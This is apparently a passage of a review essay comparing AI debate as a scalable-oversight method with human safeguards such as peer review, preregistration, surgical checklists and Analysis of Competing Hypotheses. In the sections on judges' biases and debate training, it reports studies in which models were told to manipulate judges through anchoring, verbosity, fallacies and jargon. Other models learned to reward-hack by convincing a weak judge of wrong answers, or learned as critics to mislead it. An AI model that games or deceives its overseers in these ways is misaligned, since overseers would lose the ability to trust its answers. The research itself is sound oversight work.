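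Many early successes also depended on hiding evidence from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a passage that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the passage, and the software highlighted genuine quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models as debaters. Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence helped indicate which verdicts were right. Those who judged from a finished transcript were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

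In these experiments a debater could help the judge just by quoting the right passage. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer had no reason to quote it. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Some of debate's advantage therefore came from finding evidence rather than testing arguments. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too.

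Hiding evidence from the judge can be realistic, since a person supervising an AI system may not have time to read everything the system has read. But debate's success with hidden passages is weak evidence that it helps a judge who has all the evidence but finds the reasoning hard to follow.

### People as judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps judges who already have strong beliefs. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks do. Over three rounds, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. Both cited sources, and the judges could question them. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after the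 debate.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15 points for mainstream judges and 5 for sceptics, though the sceptics' figure could be due to chance. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The advantage differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

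A lone consultant arguing for the wrong answer persuaded about half of the judges who had started with the right one to abandon it. Consultancy also left human judges overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and a judge who always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

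Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. The topics were scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of organs. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false statement was that the government funded exploratory research and concluded such flights were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had far more information about the topics than the judges did, but they had no hidden document.

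| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but its advantage over consultancy is less certain. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and a final difference of 9 points between groups this small could easily be due to chance. The changes in individual answers are better evidence. After debate, 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. After consultancy, 16 switched to it and 18 switched away, and confidence rose more than it did after debate.

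These judges were still unreliable after debate. Among people who began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Confident verdicts were again more likely to be right. In a larger pool that included people from another of the experiments, 61% of all verdicts were right after debate, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

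### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Most of these models probably already knew the relevant facts, so a debate gave them little new information but exposed them to a fluent argument for the wrong answer. Consultancy didn't help Claude Sonnet 4 either. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

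Carro and colleagues told the models to adopt a false general belief so that the judges would start out wrong. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judge both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its answer may have been following the first instruction.

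Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. In their version, a proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution, and a critic from the same model decides whether to agree. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem and the solution, then judges whether the solution is right. They compared debate with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

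They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict, to see how often it had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
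|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing was 7.3 points. In all three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. A better critic and a judge who checked its objections always appeared together, so these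 five pairings can't show whether either would be enough alone.

A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. Removing the later rounds of argument did not measurably change the judges' scores in the three successful pairings, and 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, at least on the programming problems, where adding a second consultant did not close the gap. Elasky and colleagues did not run that control on the logic puzzles.

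These critics worked much like the verifiers that check answers without a debate. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a user could have accepted the critic's verdict without a judge. A judge becomes important when the critic may have a reason to mislead. These critics had little reason to, because they could agree with a solution and nobody had trained them to win.

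Judges much weaker than the debaters may need a different procedure. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models with different answers work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check, instead of trying to persuade the judge.

### Exploiting the judge's biases

A debater can win without being right by exploiting a bias in the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much this matters with four short detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each made an opening statement, an argument and a rebuttal. The judges read the debate but not the story.

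Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to the facts in its opening statement, so that they frame everything that follows.
- **Verbosity:** the debater uses more words and adds a supporting reason.
- **Overlooked fallacies:** the debater relies on a faulty form of argument, such as a false choice between two options.
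- **Jargon:** the debater uses technical or legal language that adds no substance.

Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of each manipulated debate and left the other side's words unchanged. In half of these debates, the rewritten side accused the real culprit, which let them separate the effect of the manipulation from the effect of being right. They used 64 manipulated debates and four unmanipulated ones. They tried each manipulated debate on six AI judges and kept it only if it moved at least one judge toward the manipulated side and none away from it. Any manipulation the 369 human participants saw had therefore already worked on at least one model. Each participant judged one debate, with a bonus for identifying the culprit.

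| Who used the manipulation | Judges | Sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

Judges sided with the manipulative debater 59% of the time. Liu and colleagues compared the last two rows to remove the advantage of speaking first. Moving the manipulation from the second speaker to the first raised the first speaker's share by 17.2 points. Half of that, 8.6 points, is the estimated benefit of manipulation (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

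This is good evidence that style can sway a verdict when the underlying evidence is the same, but the size of the effect is less certain. Only the second speaker did better with the manipulation than in the unmanipulated debates. That could be due to chance, because just 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates.

Judges who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. After giving their verdicts, judges said which side had seemed more biased. The 30% who identified the manipulative side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But this difference could also arise if people are more willing to call a side biased once they have decided against it. Those who identified the manipulative side were no better at finding the culprit. That side was right as often as it was wrong, so distrusting it led judges to the wrong verdict about as often as to the right one.

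People with experience of debating or judging debates were not reliably more accurate than others, and people familiar with the particular bias followed it just as often as those who weren't. People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those who said they didn't. Judges who cited physical evidence for their decision were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations, but most of the judges who cited it were judging the two easier stories. These judges also sided with the manipulative debater 69% of the time.

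Speaking order appeared to matter more than the manipulations. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and some of the difference may come from how hard the stories were. Carro and colleagues used each debate in both orders to guard against order effects.

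Liu and colleagues told these debaters to use manipulation, so the study shows that human judges are vulnerable, but not how often a debater would discover these tactics by itself. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can win using only true statements and still leave the judge with an interpretation of the evidence that the debater chose for its own purposes. A correct verdict would not reveal this subtler risk.

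### Would a jury help?

Adding judges is not enough if they all share a bias. If each of eleven jurors independently has a 59% chance of siding with a manipulative debater, a majority will do so 73% of the time. Voudouris and colleagues have argued that a diverse jury could protect a debate from such tactics, because a trick that works on one juror might not work on another.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel, though not against debaters who were trying to exploit a bias. They grouped human judges who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the best result of any procedure they tried with people.

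In the experiments these judges came from, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. Three such judges with independent errors would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, and the groups did roughly that well. But the groups did not overcome beliefs their members shared. When most members had started with the right general belief, the vote was right in 83% of groups, compared with 42% when most had started with the wrong one.

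Talking to one another after the debate didn't help people. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Carro and colleagues built panels of AI judges and gave the members different general beliefs. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the accuracy of a majority vote rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, which could be due to chance. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven were not reliably better than panels of three.

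Diversity did matter when the judges deliberated. Deliberation raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when they combined different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% when every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. In diverse panels of three, the rates were 19% and 26%.

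This result supports the case for diverse juries, but the diverse judges also had different demographic personas in their prompts, so the benefit may not have come from using different models. Carro and colleagues did not test voting among diverse AI judges, the simplest form of the jury proposal.

### Debate as a training signal

In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a model produces answers, an AI judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model can learn to score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better, which is called *reward hacking*. The judge's bias matters more here than its noise, because a systematic error rewards the same bad behaviour every time, which teaches the model to repeat it.

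Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can prevent this. Irving and colleagues had this use of debate in mind, though it is not purely procedural. Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes favoured it, the model received a reward of 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic.

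Both versions used the correct answers only to measure progress. A third version used them as the reward, to show how well training could go with a perfect judge.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the weak judge and a perfect one, or 2.1 of 4.7 points. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, and the judge continued to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while rewards kept rising, because the model was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. In a field without an answer key, developers could not see this decline, so they would not know when to stop training.

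The critic can learn to exploit the judge too. In early trials it soon won almost every debate that way, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words to restore the balance. They think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge.

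More rounds helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver reply to the critique made this judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. The reply made no difference with the normal judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique was enough for judges who checked it.

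In a further test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge of the truth about each solution. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions correctly when that was its only task. Learning to recognise the truth was therefore much easier for the model than learning to persuade this judge of it.

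## How well do human institutional safeguards work?

Journals, hospitals, courts and intelligence agencies have used most of these procedures for decades. Researchers have run fewer controlled tests of them than their reputation suggests, and some of the best-known procedures catch fewer than half of errors.

### Peer review

In peer review, experts judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. At NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, at least three reviewers usually score each paper. They then discuss it, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends a decision.

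NeurIPS has twice tested how much a paper's outcome depends on who reviews it. Cortes and Lawrence ran the conference in 2014 and sent a tenth of the papers to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test in 2021, in which the reviewers did not know that a second committee had the same paper.

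| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if committees decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If two committees had each accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of submissions (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The actual committees disagreed less often than that, but a different set of reviewers would still have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

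Many of the splits were close calls. If a borderline acceptance paired with a rejection, and some similar near misses, count as agreement, the share of splits in 2021 falls to 16%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

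Discussion did little to increase agreement between the committees. In 2021, the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before authors replied and reviewers conferred, and 0.586 afterwards.

Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency, and that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once leniency is removed, then, about half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share. Averaging should help with this. If three reviewers' opinions were independent, the two committees' averages would have a correlation of

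1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75

The observed correlation was only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as a good match for their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for two single reviewers. The low correlation suggests that reviewers on the same committee agreed with each other more than independent reviewers would have, perhaps because discussion drew their scores together.

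This kind of test, like Kahneman's exercise with insurance underwriters, measures noise and can't show whether the committees were right. In Cortes and Lawrence's example, two committees that both choose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. As a rough test of correctness, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Reviewers seem better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. But citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the narrow range of scores among accepted papers would weaken any correlation.

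A more direct test is to plant errors in a paper and count how many the reviewers find. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three such papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

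At the first of those rates, three reviewers who missed errors independently of one another would together find 64% of the major errors, or between five and six of the nine. They would find fewer if they tended to miss the same ones. Some errors were easier to find than others. In all three papers, the error reviewers detected most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection noticed it.

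Training peer reviewers seems to help only slightly. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reviews ten randomised trials. In one of them, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane has little confidence in most of the evidence.

### Hiding the authors' names

In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper but the authors don't know who reviewed it. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names, so that reviewers can't favour famous authors.

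Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared single-blind and double-blind reviewing at a computer science conference. Four people reviewed each paper, and only two of them could see the authors' names and affiliations. This is a strong design because both pairs judged the same papers, so any difference in quality between famous and unknown authors' work affects both pairs equally. Seeing the names and affiliations raised the odds of a favourable recommendation by a factor of about 1.6 for papers by famous authors or from top universities, and about 2.1 for papers from top companies. A factor of 1.6 would raise a 30% chance to about 41%.

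*The present and future of peer review* (2025) cites a similar result for medical conference abstracts. When reviewers could see the authors' details, they favoured prestigious institutions in the United States and other English-speaking countries. But *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments on bias in peer review are few, often cover just one journal or conference, and sometimes reach conflicting conclusions.

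The WSDM experiment shows that names influence reviewers, but not that names make them less accurate. A laboratory's record of careful work might be a reason to trust measurements that a reviewer can't check. Most people would still want reviewers to ignore that record, partly because newcomers don't have one. Hiding names from reviewers also doesn't reduce noise in their decisions. NeurIPS used double-blind review in 2021, and repeating the review would still have replaced half of the accepted papers.

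### Registering a study in advance

A researcher who measures many outcomes can report whichever turns out best. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers publicly state their main outcome, and ideally how they will analyse it, before they see any results.

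Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and all the later ones had. The main outcome showed a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 earlier trials (57%) but only 2 of the 25 later ones (8%).

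The best evidence that registration caused the drop is in the trials' other outcomes. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their declared main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have reported success, much as the earlier ones did.

This is still a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin rule out the explanation that later trials compared new drugs with effective older ones, because about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. Earlier trials also more often measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. But the drop is just as steep among trials that counted deaths, strokes and other clinical events. Roughly 7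 of 14 of these trials showed a benefit in the earlier period and 1 of 21 in the later one. Another explanation, that the most effective heart drugs may have come first, is harder to rule out. Beta blockers and treatments for high blood pressure had already succeeded by the 1980s, which left less for later drugs to add.

Other medical comparisons give conflicting results. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 89% of unregistered trials reported favourable results, compared with 64% of registered ones, but only 35 trials were unregistered. In *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, which covers acupuncture, the figures were 56% and 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Clinical trial registration was associated with lower risk of bias*, registered trials did better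 on almost every standard criterion of trial quality, so even a clear difference in results might not be due to registration itself.

In psychology, the strongest result concerns Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 Registered Reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose this format for claims they doubt. Lower research quality is an unlikely explanation. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared papers of both kinds and rated the Registered Reports as much more rigorous and no less original.

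Ordinary preregistration, without the journal's commitment, looks much weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples but did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects.

How well preregistration works may depend on how detailed it is. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur and Cook analysed 15,992 test results from economics experiments published between 2018 and 2021. They looked for p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until its result counts as significant. Preregistered studies showed about as much p-hacking as others, but those with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. The published version adds that many registrations had no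 plan, or one too vague to limit what the researchers did later.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team stops at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The checklist is meant to catch lapses by people who already know what to do.

In 2009 Haynes and colleagues published a test of the surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced it. *Surgical checklists* (2013) gives the relative reductions as 47% for deaths and 36% for complications, and calls evaluations of the checklist "overwhelmingly positive".

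A later study by Urbach and colleagues was less encouraging. It covered hospitals across Ontario, Canada, which had adopted checklists under pressure from a provincial rule that made them report their checklist use publicly. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a relative reduction of 8.5% that was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with a small benefit, but not with a near-halving of deaths.

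Both studies compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements in care could have contributed to either result. A Scottish study in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) is less vulnerable to this problem because it also followed patients who did not have surgery. Deaths among surgical patients fell by 36.6% in relative terms, and the other patients showed no similar improvement. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so the programme's other measures may have contributed to the fall.

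Hospitals may also differ in how much they can gain from a checklist. A checklist can prevent only the lapses that staff would otherwise make, so a hospital that already gives antibiotics on time gains little from an item about antibiotics. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, reports that complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% at a site in the Philippines and from 12.4% to 8.0% at one in England.

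How staff use a checklist probably also matters, but this is hard to test. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links use of a checklist at a Brazilian heart hospital to a 62% reduction in deaths. But teams may skip a checklist in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die, which would make the checklist look effective even if it did nothing.

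### Opposing lawyers and devil's advocates

In an adversarial hearing, each side finds and presents its own evidence, while in an inquisitorial hearing a neutral official finds and presents most of it. Supporters of the adversarial system argue that it keeps a judge from settling on an early impression, because one side always has a reason to argue against that impression.

Thibaut, Walker and Lind used a simulated assault case in 1972 to test whether hearing opposing lawyers reduces bias. They first gave some participants an expectation about the verdict, then presented the same evidence through either two opposing lawyers or one neutral presenter. The expectation had less effect on participants who heard opposing lawyers.

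A second experiment by the same group, in 1973, found a drawback to using opposing lawyers. Law students played the lawyers and had to pay for each piece of evidence they gathered. When the facts favoured the other side, adversarial lawyers searched harder than neutral investigators did, so the judge heard evidence that was more evenly balanced than the facts were. Opposition therefore corrected the judge's bias but introduced bias into the evidence. A judge with strong prejudices gains from hearing both sides argue, but if the facts are lopsided, equal advocacy makes the case look closer than it is.

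Organisations without opposing parties sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the group's preferred option. In 2001 Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared this role with sincere disagreement. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the devil's advocate actually held the assigned view. People may find it easier to dismiss an argument when they know someone was assigned to make it. The experiment did not measure whether groups reached the right answer.

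A small study by Convertino and colleagues, who observed nine groups of three students analysing evidence, is consistent with this. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that every group favoured evidence for its initial belief, but the tendency was stronger in groups whose members began with similar beliefs. Nine groups are too few to establish that difference.

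### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach their staff structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for reasoning about evidence. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised to counter confirmation bias. Its central steps are:

1. List all the hypotheses as the columns of a table and the evidence as the rows.
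2. Rate how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
3. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
4. Add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis, and prefer the hypothesis with the smallest total.

The last step is meant to stop analysts from gathering support for a favourite hypothesis, but it also discards information. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. The first hypothesis is rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and the second is rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second higher, although almost nothing supports it.

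Fifty British intelligence analysts took part in a test of the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Half of them, chosen at random, received their usual ACH training and then used the method on a problem. The others worked on the problem however they liked and were trained afterwards. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, knowing each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe. If the traits are treated as independent, the correct probabilities are 46% for the most likely tribe and 31%, 15% and 8% for the others.

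| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Named the likeliest tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |

The first three differences could be due to chance, but the last could not. Its obvious cause is that ACH has no step for considering how common each possibility is to begin with. ACH helped analysts judge which traits were most informative, but this did not improve their final answers. The last two rows come from Dhami and colleagues' analysis of the written work from the same experiment.

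Only 5 of the 25 analysts relied on negative ratings alone, as step 4 of ACH requires, and most also counted supporting evidence. Defenders of ACH could object that these analysts didn't really follow the method, but the experiment still tests ACH as trained analysts use it, which is what an agency gets from the training. Defenders could also object that real intelligence rarely comes as exact percentages. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested a more realistic version with 227 Canadian graduates, who read vague statements from informants of varying reliability. ACH did not make their judgments more consistent with one another or with their own reading of the evidence. This version had no right answers, so it could not measure accuracy.

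The bias that ACH targets may also be less common than its designers assumed. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 62 Dutch military analysts a problem in which counting only the supporting evidence would lead to one answer, and weighing the conflicting evidence would lead to another. Most of the analysts did not rely only on the supporting evidence. In a separate experiment with 161 university staff and students, setting out the evidence in a standard ACH table did not reduce confirmation bias, but a table with the hypotheses as rows instead of columns did. It may be easier to follow one hypothesis at a time along a row, but a single experiment is too little evidence to base a method on.

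### Averaging separate judgments

Mandel and colleagues made the analysts' answers much more accurate by processing them afterwards. They first adjusted each person's four probabilities to sum to 100%, which reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts then reduced it to 9. Together the two steps removed 61% of the error and required nothing further from the analysts.

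Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, smaller than a typical analyst's error even after the adjustment. The average of the whole group beat this, so the analysts' answers contained some information that individual noise had hidden. Most of the gain came from the first few analysts. Adding a second and a third each clearly improved accuracy, but no single addition after that did.

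Averaging works less well if everyone uses a method that pushes them toward the same mistakes. Karvetski and Mandel describe another experiment from 2020, in which people judged the probabilities of several hypotheses before and after using ACH. The group average was more accurate before they used ACH, and the difference grew with group size. One would expect this if ACH gave its users a shared bias, which averaging can't remove.

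People can also lose their independence by seeing one another's answers. In 2011 Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, several times. Some saw other people's estimates between rounds. Their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

Influence can also help. Becker, Brackbill and Centola reported in 2017 that group averages improved when people saw the estimates of a few others and everyone had equal influence. Those furthest from the truth tended to revise their answers most, which pulled the average closer to it. When one person was much more influential than the rest, the group moved toward that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. It is therefore safest to record everyone's separate answer before allowing discussion, so the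 original average is still available if discussion makes the estimates worse.

### Where adoption outran the evidence

ACH is the clearest case of a procedure that spread before anyone had shown it worked. A 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An official 2009 manual states that ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" but, as Mandel and colleagues point out, cites no evidence. Few tests before theirs had measured accuracy, and most had very small samples.

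Enthusiasm can also lead people to later describe a study as more rigorous than it was. The paper on the Brazilian heart hospital wrongly describes the 2009 checklist study as randomised.

The procedures with the best results mostly remove a decision from people at the point where they are likely to get it wrong. Hiding names keeps reviewers from being impressed by a famous one, promising to publish a study keeps a journal from rejecting it for a dull result, and recording analysts' estimates before they see their colleagues' keeps them from copying. Reviewer training and ACH require more of people, who have to notice their own errors or weigh evidence in an unfamiliar way, and many of the trained analysts went back to their old habits. Considering the opposite is an exception, since it is a purely mental exercise and still reduced bias in Lord and colleagues' experiments.

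Institutions also tend to adopt the part of a procedure that is easiest to verify. A journal can quickly see that a study has a registration number, but comparing a detailed plan with the finished paper takes time, and the economics results suggest that the detailed plan is what matters. Ontario's hospitals had to report that they used the checklist, but nobody could tell from those reports whether a team had stopped to check or only ticked the boxes.

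## How do procedures for AI compare with human safeguards?

Very few experiments have tested the same safeguard on both people and AI models. Carro and colleagues did so by giving the same debates to human and AI judges. Most other comparisons measure how often people and models make a particular error, or how much their errors overlap, without testing a safeguard.

### Do people's errors overlap less?

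Kohli, whose nine AI judges had only about two effective votes, also estimated the figure for people. It was roughly twice as high.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, nine AI models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, ten people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Mean correlation of errors, models | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Mean correlation of errors, people | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

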